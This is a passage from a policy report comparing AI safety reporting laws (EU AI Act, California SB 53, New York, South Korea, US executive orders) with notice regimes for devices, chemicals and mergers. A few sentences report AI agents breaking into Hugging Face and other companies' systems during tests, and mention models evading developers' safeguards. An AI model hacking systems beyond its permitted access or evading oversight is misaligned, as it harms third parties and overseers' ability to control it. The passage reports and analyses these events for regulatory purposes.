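Sharing results with competitors makes a bad one more damaging to the developer, so the paper suggests removing the developer's name from versions that go outside government. It acknowledges that readers might still guess the name from the type of evaluation. It recommends that a compulsory scheme include safe harbours from liability arising from participation, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Some of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would presumably benefit from a safe harbour, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that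 affiliation.

The design addresses most of the drawbacks of reporting. It does less about companies that don't test, because a truthful "no tests run" isn't misreporting. The voluntary version offers a possible fix, in which developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. In the worked example, a deposit of slightly more than $0.6 million would be enough if a company that didn't test was certain to lose it. Somebody would still have to decide whether running the cheap test counts as good faith.

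## Have notices in other industries turned into approvals?

Some critics of AI reporting fear that notices will become licences, and some supporters hope they will. American companies in other industries have filed notices with regulators for decades, and some of those notices did become approvals.

A notice becomes an approval when lawmakers change what happens if officials don't reply. Letting officials ask for more information expands the notice but doesn't make it an approval. Under many notice laws, a company waits a set number of days and may then go ahead unless the agency objects. A short-staffed agency can't stop much under this rule, because it has to find a problem and act before the deadline. Under an approval law, the company has to wait for the agency to say yes, so a short-staffed agency causes delays.

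### Medical devices

In 1976 Congress divided medical devices into three classes by risk and required approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only for the riskiest class. The manufacturer of any other new device had to notify the FDA at least 90 days before marketing it, as the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains. People call this notice a 510(k), after the section of the law that requires it.

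From the start, a 510(k) notice required the manufacturer to name a device that was already on the market in 1976 and claim that the new one was "substantially equivalent" to it. A device with no equivalent automatically went into the highest-risk class. The FDA therefore had to judge each notice, but it mostly judged how similar the two devices were. Nobody had systematically reviewed the safety of the older devices, so a new device could qualify because it was similar to a dangerous one.

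*FDA Regulatory Programs*, an article in the trade magazine MD+DI, says early notices were a few pages long and contained very little performance data, but the process later included, in many cases, a fresh review of safety and efficacy. The Institute of Medicine describes a narrower change. The FDA could consider safety and effectiveness only when a device's technology differed from that of the older device, which was true of about 15% of the notices decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007. In those cases it could ask for clinical studies. In both accounts, the FDA asked for more evidence as new devices became less like the old ones.

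In the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, Congress accepted the FDA's fairly loose reading of "substantially equivalent" and let manufacturers compare a device with newer ones, not just those from before 1976. Lawyers also usually credit the Act with requiring manufacturers to get an FDA order finding a device equivalent before selling it. Previously, they could start selling after 90 days if the FDA hadn't objected. The new requirement turned the notice into a kind of approval, and would have done so even if the form had stayed at a few pages.

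The change doesn't seem to have made the FDA much stricter. Each year from 1976 to 2009, both before and after the 1990 Act, it found only 1% to 4% of devices not equivalent. The Institute of Medicine attributes the FDA's leniency partly to a lack of resources, since each refusal created more work for its staff. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* reports a lower success rate for 2015, when the FDA found devices equivalent in 85% of the notices it accepted for review. The other 15% may include notices that companies withdrew, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

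Courts often illustrate how light the 510(k) process is with figures from Medtronic v. Lohr, a 1996 Supreme Court case. The Eleventh Circuit's *Goodlin v. Medtronic, Inc* (1999) cites Lohr for an average review of 20 hours for a 510(k) and 1,200 hours for a full approval. But the 20-hour figure comes from an FDA official's testimony in 1987, as Shapiro (2015) points out in *Federal Courts Erroneously Continue to Claim that FDA Only Spends 20 Hours*. He asked the FDA for documents with a newer figure, and it had none. The 20-hour figure therefore predates the 1990 Act and can't show how much work the Act added.

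The FDA has said repeatedly that clearing a 510(k) is not a finding that the device is safe or effective. Under the five tests of a safety regime, the process has a pass mark and a consequence for failing, but a device passes mostly by being similar to an older one. Lawmakers who turn an AI notice into an approval could create the same kind of process if they don't decide what the approval should establish.

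### Chemicals

Besides requiring companies to report dangers they already know about, under section 8(e), the Toxic Substances Control Act requires them to send EPA a "premanufacture notice" at least 90 days before they start producing or importing a new chemical. GAO reported in 1994 that the notices included the chemical's molecular structure and anticipated uses. Companies also had to submit any toxicity data they held, but they didn't have to generate any. Executive Order 14110 treated red-teaming results in much the same way.

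In an early count, about half of the notices companies sent had no toxicity data. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that criticised the law for this, later said that 67% of notices had no test data of any kind and 85% had none on health. According to GAO, EPA filled the gap with computer models that predicted a new chemical's toxicity from chemicals with a similar structure. Defenders said the models erred on the side of caution. Critics answered that no reliable model existed for many long-term health effects other than cancer.

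These counts show that officials can run a reporting system limited to existing tests for decades and still receive very little safety evidence. An AI report with the same limit could have the same result. As with section 8(e), the counts don't prove that the duty discouraged testing.

Until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical after the review period if EPA had taken no action. Congress then changed the law so that production can start only after EPA reaches what GAO calls an "affirmative determination" on the chemical's risk. The amended law still set no minimum package of tests. Before 2016, missing data were mainly a problem for EPA, which faced a deadline with little evidence to justify a restriction. Now they are also a problem for the company, because it can't start production until EPA has enough information to make a decision.

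The clearest measured effect is delay. From 2017 to 2022, EPA typically finished fewer than 10% of its reviews within the 90-day period. The National Law Review counts 1,163 completed reviews and reports that between 53% and 90% took 181 days or more, presumably depending on the year. These figures don't show whether the chemicals that reached the market after 2016 were any safer, as Congress presumably intended.

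The European Union took a different approach with REACH, its 2006 regulation on chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it, and the data it must provide increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. At the lowest level, the required data are mostly basic properties and simpler toxicity tests. The highest levels can require long-term animal studies, which the company has to propose to the European Chemicals Agency before running.

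REACH uses tonnage much as AI rules use compute. Tonnage is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, since a factory may use 100 tonnes of a substance in sealed equipment without exposing anyone. REACH deals with this by requiring relatively little information at the lowest tonnage level and more at each higher one. A company generally can't register by saying it has no data, but it can sometimes use existing studies or data on similar substances instead of new tests.

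Under ordinary REACH registration, a company can still normally start three weeks after it files unless the agency objects, and the agency initially checks only whether the filing is complete, not the quality of the data. A separate part of REACH does require permission for some of the most hazardous substances. So the EU required testing without making companies wait for approval, whereas Congress made them wait but didn't set a fixed list of tests. Lawmakers could adopt either requirement for AI without the other.

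### Mergers

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Department of Justice before completing certain large mergers, and then usually to wait 30 days. The FTC's *HSR Final Rule Supporting Statement* (2024) explains that the wait gives the agencies time to ask a court to stop an illegal merger. If the agencies do nothing, the companies can merge. If the agencies want more information, they send a "Second Request", as they did for about 3% of notified deals from 2001 to 2020.

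Companies fill in a form that dates from 1978. It covered the parties, their revenues by product, the terms of the deal and any "studies or analyses of the acquisition". That last item is a bit like asking an AI developer for tests it has already run, because the company hands over its own assessment but doesn't have to write a new one. The form barely changed for 46 years. In 2000, Congress reduced the burden by raising the deal size above which companies have to file.

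In 2023 the FTC proposed 34 new categories of information. It cut these to about 20 in the final rule, which its commissioners passed 5-0 in 2024, according to Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster* (2026). Companies now had to write new material for the form, explaining the reasons for a deal and describing where their businesses overlapped. The government estimated that the average time per filing would rise from 37 hours to 105. At $583 an hour and 3,515 filings a year, the additional 68 hours would cost companies about $139.3 million a year.

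In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Federal Trade Commission*, struck the new rule down. The Act lets the FTC require information that is "necessary and appropriate" for spotting illegal mergers. Judge Jeremy Kernodle followed an earlier appeals court decision about GPS trackers on fishing boats, and took those words to mean that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs. He found that the FTC hadn't shown this:

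- Its lawyers couldn't name one illegal merger in the old form's 46 years that the new form would have prevented.
- It relied on a study of hospital mergers that had raised prices. But the agency had sent Second Requests in the problem cases, so the old form had done its job.
- About 92% of notified mergers needed no investigation, and those companies would pay for a longer form that gave officials little or no benefit.

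WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026) reports that the FTC argued the judge had used the wrong standard by asking for an actual example of a missed merger. The FTC had a point, because officials are unlikely to have good records of a danger that their form didn't reveal. But the judge replied that the FTC itself had justified the rule by saying it would catch harmful mergers.

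The old form came back into use on 19 March 2026, when the Fifth Circuit refused to keep the new one in place during the appeal. In May, the court put the appeal on hold while the FTC considered another revision, which the agency hoped to propose by the end of the year (Mondaq, *HSR Update*, 2026). Companies were still using the old form in November, according to the National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*. The new, longer form had been compulsory for about 13 months, which was probably too short to learn whether it caught more illegal mergers.

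The dispute is now over which form the next revision should start from. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which sued along with other business groups, objects to the agencies starting from the form that the court struck down, according to the National Law Review's *HSR Form Dispute* (2026). Critics of Executive Order 14110 had a similar problem finding an earlier version to compare it with.

Throughout these changes, companies could still merge once the waiting period ended if the agencies took no action, even though the paperwork nearly tripled. A notice requirement can also carry large penalties without becoming an approval requirement. In November 2026 a court judgment required two medical device companies, Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech, to pay $12 million, the largest penalty ever for failing to make a merger filing. The government alleged that they had kept the price of a deal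 just under the filing threshold by leaving out a related $25 million investment. The companies deny breaking the law. Developers near a compute threshold could try something similar by counting one large training run as two smaller ones.

### A notice that seems to have stayed short

Companies that raise money privately, without registering the offering, file a notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It gives basic facts about the company and the sale. The SEC doesn't approve the offering, and the company normally files within 15 days after its first sale, so there is no waiting period.

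In July 2013 the SEC proposed to expand Form D. The agency was about to let companies advertise some private offerings to the public and wanted to monitor the results. The proposal would have required companies to supply more information, and those that had failed to file in the previous five years could have lost the use of the exemption for a year (SEC, 2013). Companies would also have had to file at least 15 days before they began advertising, according to the National Law Review's *Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Proposes Additional Amendments to Form D* (2013).

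Small companies had reason to object to expanding Form D. In its *Comment Letter re SEC Regulation D Rule 506* (2015), the Texas law firm Whitaker Chalk complained that investors never receive the form, and that a company could lose its exemption over a technical mistake on it and have to refund its investors. The SEC doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal, though it may never have formally rejected it. Form D therefore looks like a notice that was never expanded, but it's a weaker example than one that Congress or a court had deliberately kept short.

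Even the 2013 version wouldn't have required approval, but the SEC would have learned about an offering before the advertising began and had a chance to intervene. Lawmakers can't argue about what an agency's silence means unless the agency gets notice in advance.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Congress, rather than an agency, ended the rules that let companies proceed with devices and chemicals if officials didn't reply. The FDA and the FTC asked for more information under laws they already had. An AI reporting duty could probably grow in the same way, since the Commerce Department planned to write its own questionnaire. Turning the duty into an approval would have been much harder, because Executive Order 14110 set no waiting period before release. A developer could file its quarterly report and release a model the next day. The government would have had to create a waiting period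 and then forbid release until officials replied.

The merger ruling is of limited use to AI companies challenging a longer questionnaire. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is worded more loosely than the phrase Kernodle interpreted, because it uses "or" instead of "and" and leaves the choice to the President. His point about companies paying for a form nobody needs is also weaker when at most 15 companies have to report, compared with thousands of merger filings a year. But he also found the FTC's rule arbitrary, partly because the agency hadn't adequately explained why it rejected cheaper alternatives. A Commerce Department rule might face the same objection, in which case the Department would want to explain better than the FTC did which dangers a shorter report would miss.

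The biggest difference between chemicals and AI is that toxicologists have standard tests for many kinds of harm, while AI evaluators don't yet have comparable methods for most dangerous capabilities. REACH can list required tests by tonnage because laboratories know how to run them. An AI law that followed REACH, with test requirements that increased at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, would have to name tests that might be out of date within a year or two. If the law instead copied the 2016 chemicals change, officials would have to decide whether a model was safe enough using much less information than EPA has, and the delays could be worse.

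The 510(k) method of comparing a product with an older one wouldn't work well for AI either. Developers spend more on compute largely so that a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't. If officials required close similarity, the most important models would fail the comparison. A more lenient standard would let through a series of small changes that added up to a very different model.

An AI agency would have far fewer files to read than these agencies do. At the time of MD+DI's article, the FDA received about 5,000 device notices a year, and it tended to clear them partly because it lacked the staff to do anything else. With 15 developers, an AI agency could review each model properly if it could hire people who understood the results. Mistakes with AI might also be harder to undo. A court can sometimes break up a merged company, and a regulator can order a chemical off the market,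 but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. That is a reason to care more about what happens before release, though it doesn't improve the available tests.

Four cases can't show whether notices generally turn into approvals. The device, chemical and merger notices are well known because people fought over them, and a notice that officials have simply filed since 1976 is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit or have its history written. A fair test would start with every notice that federal law required in a given year, say 1980, and count how many later came to require an agency's consent. The list would include the device and chemical notices, and probably many forms that nobody has ever proposed to change.

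## How do laws in force separate the compute notice from the safety report?

The European Union's AI Act puts the compute notice and the safety duties in separate articles, with different contents and deadlines. California and South Korea, whose laws took effect in January 2026, don't require a compute notice and use compute only to help decide which developers have to report on safety.

### The notice to Brussels

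The Act's heaviest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) with "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm. A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it has them once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as of July 2026, sets out what happens next:

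1. The provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market) notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. The notification includes the information necessary to show that the model meets the threshold. In practice this means the compute estimate and the method behind it.
3. The provider may add arguments that this model, exceptionally, doesn't present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.
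4. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the group.

The two weeks can start when a company learns that it will cross the threshold, so the notice may arrive before training begins. The reason given in the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*) is that companies allocate compute in advance. A company that decides on 20 April to start a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations on 1 May has to notify the European Commission by 4 May. Under the rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, the same company could have waited until 15 July.

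The notice doesn't have to contain test results or describe security measures, so it is close to a pure compute notification. Providers can still include test results in their counter-arguments, since testing is the obvious way to show that a large model is harmless, and a company that has run no tests will find this hard to show. Under Executive Order 14110, a company could answer fully by reporting that it had run no tests, but under the Act the model keeps its classification until the provider gives good reasons to remove it. The Act therefore rewards testing only when the developer expects the results to show that its model is weak.

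The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. So a company that stops training just short of 10²⁵ operations avoids having to send the notice but may still have to meet the safety duties.

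Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No list appears to be public, although providers have had to submit notices since 2 August 2025. Outsiders therefore can't count the notices or check whether any provider has successfully contested the classification.

### The duties in Article 55

A model's classification triggers the safety duties, so a provider can't avoid them by failing to file the compute notice. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* lists model evaluation first. The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include adversarial testing (red-teaming). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

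Article 55 clearly meets one of the five tests of a safety regime, that testing be compelled, because a provider that has run no tests has broken the law. The article prescribes a method only loosely, given the shortage of standard protocols. It also has no pass mark. The provider must mitigate the risks, but the article doesn't specify how low the remaining risk must be.

Article 55 doesn't require providers to send their test results to anyone. They keep the results in their technical documentation and hand them over if the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks. Under the Act alone, officials automatically receive the compute notice and any reports of serious incidents, but have to request everything else.

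### The Model Report

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, made the test results a regular filing. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign any of the code.

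Signatories with a model above the threshold write two safety documents. The Safety and Security Framework explains how the company assesses and manages risks across its models. The Safety and Security Model Report describes one model's behavior, the evaluations the company ran, their results and the safeguards it applied. In this report, the company must also justify its decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. It includes any reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would rarely reveal a danger that shows up in 2 of 1,000 attempts, but the Office can ask for more samples.

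For a new model, the filings come in this order:

- The compute notice is due within two weeks of the company learning that it will cross the threshold.
- The company has to settle its Framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to send the Framework to the Office.
- The Model Report is due by the time of release. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version first.
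- The company updates the report when its reasons for accepting the risk may no longer hold, and at least every six months if the model is among its most capable.
- Reports of serious incidents are due between two and 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm.

The Commission receives compute notices, requests for reassessment, incident reports, and Frameworks and Model Reports through one secure portal, but its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists them as separate submissions.

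This separation has a practical benefit, because officials can't send the notice back over a thin safety section. They may learn about a training run months before they see a result from it. The notice still creates work for the company, because the four-week deadline for the Framework runs from the date of the notice. The email in the American proposal would similarly have led to a questionnaire. But a European provider can read the safety duties in advance, whereas an American one would have had to wait for the Bureau of Industry and Security to write the questions.

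Meta still has to do everything in Article 55. The Code is one optional way to comply, and a provider that hasn't signed it must show the Commission that it has adequate alternative means. The guidelines page lists a separate report for showing this. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

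Each company that signs the Code defines the levels of risk it considers acceptable and agrees not to release a model that exceeds them. The Office can dispute the company's reasoning, but it has no official numerical limit to compare the result with.

Most of this stays confidential. Signatories publish summaries of the Framework and Model Report only when necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the Act protects any trade secrets the Office obtains.

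### What the AI Office can do with the reports

Until August 2026, the Office could only ask providers to cooperate. It had held technical discussions with them for a year, and the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still calls these discussions its "first tool of choice". Since 2 August, the Office has also had formal powers, which Christoph describes as an escalating sequence.

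Article 91 lets the Commission request a provider's documentation, including its test records. If that isn't enough to judge compliance, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

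Christoph summarises one of the Article 93 powers as making providers comply with their obligations, but the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* is narrower. It lets the Commission request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but not Article 55. The Commission can request mitigation measures only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, so the Office has to test the model first, even if the Model Report is worrying. The power to restrict or recall a model doesn't have the same condition, so the Act oddly seems to make the milder measure harder to use. Perhaps the drafters expected fines to deal with ordinary breaches of Article 55.

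The provider can release a model without waiting for a reply, so neither the notice nor the Model Report is an approval. A late Model Report can arrive three weeks after release. Unlike the American order, the law includes a power to have a model withdrawn, but it works best on models that stay on the developer's own computers.

Before August the Office also had no right to examine a model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* describes how, in May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. Even with the new power, outside events can interfere. After US export control orders, the EU waited months to test Mythos, and an EU official admitted that it could happen again, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will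 they?*

### The first requests for information

The Commission used Article 91 within the month. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two sets. One asked developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. It's therefore unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

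The requests followed break-ins by AI models during tests. In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had briefed the Commission privately before the news came out.

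By November the Commission was less satisfied. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had answered the August requests, that the Office was analysing the replies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports. But the reports hadn't given the Commission the full picture, and it had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November it sent both companies more questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had since changed.

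The Commission therefore had to ask for a basic count of incidents after a year of compulsory incident reporting. Virkkunen attributed this to companies sometimes not knowing what their agents are doing. If so, a stricter form wouldn't have helped much, because a developer can't report an incident that it hasn't noticed.

Virkkunen also said the AI Act obliges companies to have external experts test very capable models. Article 55 requires testing but doesn't require that outsiders do it. That requirement comes from the Code, which allows exceptions, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

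A more serious dispute is whether the safety duties apply to a model still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say the current rules don't cover research, testing or development. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Commission can enforce the rules "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

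Both sides can cite the text on whether the safety duty applies before release. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use, and that wording would have little effect if the duty began only at release. The compute notice more clearly applies before release, because Article 52 expressly requires a company to file when it learns that a model will cross the threshold. If the lawmakers are right that the safety duty begins only at release, the Office could know about a large model for months without any power over how the company tests it.

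Regnier told AFP that the rules had already made providers give information to regulators, but he declined to elaborate. By late November, the Commission didn't appear to have announced a fine, a restriction or a formal evaluation of a model under its new powers. In an open letter, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with the full range of penalties. The groups also complained that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They want the EU to be able to check both compute figures and test results.

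Checking would take staff, and a Commission official told Soares in July that the Office had 145, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. AFP later put the total at about 125. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts.

### California publishes the safety report

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

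The law applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer counts as "large", and has more to do, if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Compute and revenue decide who has to comply, but the company doesn't have to report its training compute to the state. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four duties, and all of them concern safety:

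- Large developers publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks and protect their model weights.
- Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model.
- Large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.
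- Every frontier developer reports critical safety incidents to the same office.

A smaller company's transparency report covers simple matters such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give their results and describe the role outsiders played. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that a company can put all of this in a system card, the document many developers already publish with a new model. This keeps the extra work fairly small.

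California has reversed the approach of Executive Order 14110, which kept test results confidential. Customers, journalists and rival researchers can read what a large developer says about its tests and criticise it. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the company can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A reader may therefore learn that the company tested for biological risks and judged them acceptable, without learning enough to repeat the test.

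SB 53 compels testing less directly than the EU does. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers how it assesses catastrophic risk. The company chooses the tests and the thresholds, so a vague framework is easier to obey than a precise one. But a company that promises a particular test and skips it has broken the law, so SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable, which the American order could do only incidentally. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but nobody can use SB 53 to block a release.

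In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of this kind of breach, arguing that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its published framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute shows why a framework's wording matters under SB 53. The attorney general doesn't appear to have brought a public case over it, or against any other developer under the law.

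The reports on internal use cover risks that a report published at release would miss, because a company may use a powerful model on its own research for months before the public sees it. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The bill summary in Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* refers to "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company with no assessment would have nothing to send. But the framework has to cover internal use too, so a large developer would find it hard to explain why it had no assessment.

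Incident reports are due within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists, among other incidents, a loss of control that injures someone and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. July's attack on Hugging Face would be a difficult case. A break-in at another company isn't enough by itself to require a report, and this one doesn't seem to have injured anyone, so the agents' developer would have had to decide whether they had deceived it in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

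These reports are exempt from California's public records law, but officials can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incidents without identifying the companies, and the public has no official count until the first summary appears.

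Because California doesn't collect compute notices, it has no reliable list of the companies the law covers. An obscure developer that crosses 10²⁶ operations and publishes nothing would be much harder to spot than a well-known one, at least until it released the model, and officials wouldn't know that a report was missing.

### New York and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the Act much closer to California's law. It now relies mainly on disclosure, with similar frameworks and transparency reports, and uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the same $500 million revenue test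 for large developers.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. Large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners with this office. This fills part of the gap in California's law, because officials will know which companies should be reporting. They still won't know how much compute each company has used. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states' laws could lose much of their force if Congress passes one of the bills that would override them.

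South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, uses training compute as a trigger for safety reporting and does not require a separate compute notice. Its strictest safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet criteria on how advanced they are and how much they could affect people. The developer must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Minister of Science and ICT.

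The minister can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for anyone who can afford such a training run. The government said it would hold off on fines for at least a year. No developer's safety filing under these provisions appears to be public.

### The laws side by side

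| Law | Trigger | Compute facts filed | Test results filed | Published or confidential | Testing compelled | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Yes, within two weeks | On request; in a Model Report if the company signed the Code | Mostly confidential | Yes | Yes, the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
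| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | No | Large developers summarise results | Transparency reports published; internal-use and incident reports go to the state | Large developers must follow their own published frameworks | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | No, but large developers identify themselves | Large developers summarise results | Transparency reports published; incident reports go to the state | Much the same as California | No |
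| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ operations, plus further criteria | No separate notice | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | Filed with the ministry | Risk assessment, yes | The minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation |

A company whose model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would have to file only under the European law. A large Californian company that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and planned to sell it in Europe would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of deciding on the training run. Californian officials might not learn of the model until the company assessed the risks of using it internally or released it to the public.

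## What has the US federal government asked of developers since 2025?

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he ended the federal duty to report on large training runs, and Congress hadn't replaced it by early December 2026. Officials have mostly asked developers to let the government test new models before release. In June 2026 they also made one company take two models offline, without a reporting law to rely on. Members of Congress have since proposed requiring reports again.

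### Early access under Executive Order 14409

The requests began as agreements with individual companies. The Decoder article *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to submit new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, before release.

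In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* treats Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, as a response to Mythos and similar models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes a procedure with roughly four steps:

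1. A developer chooses to submit a model to the government.
2. Agencies measure the model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. If it scores above a classified threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
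4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order gives no criteria for choosing them.

Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days, and one would have made the review compulsory. The final order rules out reading any part of it as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have required preclearance anyway, because the order doesn't invoke a statute that would support it.

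The order uses a classified benchmark instead of a compute threshold. Developers can estimate a model's compute before training but not its score on the benchmark, so they may have to submit a finished model to find out whether the order covers it. The benefit is that the order can cover a small model with dangerous skills. Tech Policy Press argues that a classified score, like a compute threshold, should be used only to select models for fuller evaluation. This benchmark measures only hacking ability, so it could miss a model that is poor at cyberattacks but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

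### Testing a model instead of asking for results

Under the new order, officials run the tests themselves instead of reading the results of companies' own tests, as they did under Executive Order 14110. A company therefore can't pick an easy test or leave out a bad result, and officials can compare models because they use the same benchmark for each one.

But government testing gives officials no information about companies that don't take part. It also can't give them advance notice of a training run, because testing requires a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to participate, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short to identify the risks. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their red-teaming results. Officials might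 therefore collect developers' results as well as produce their own.

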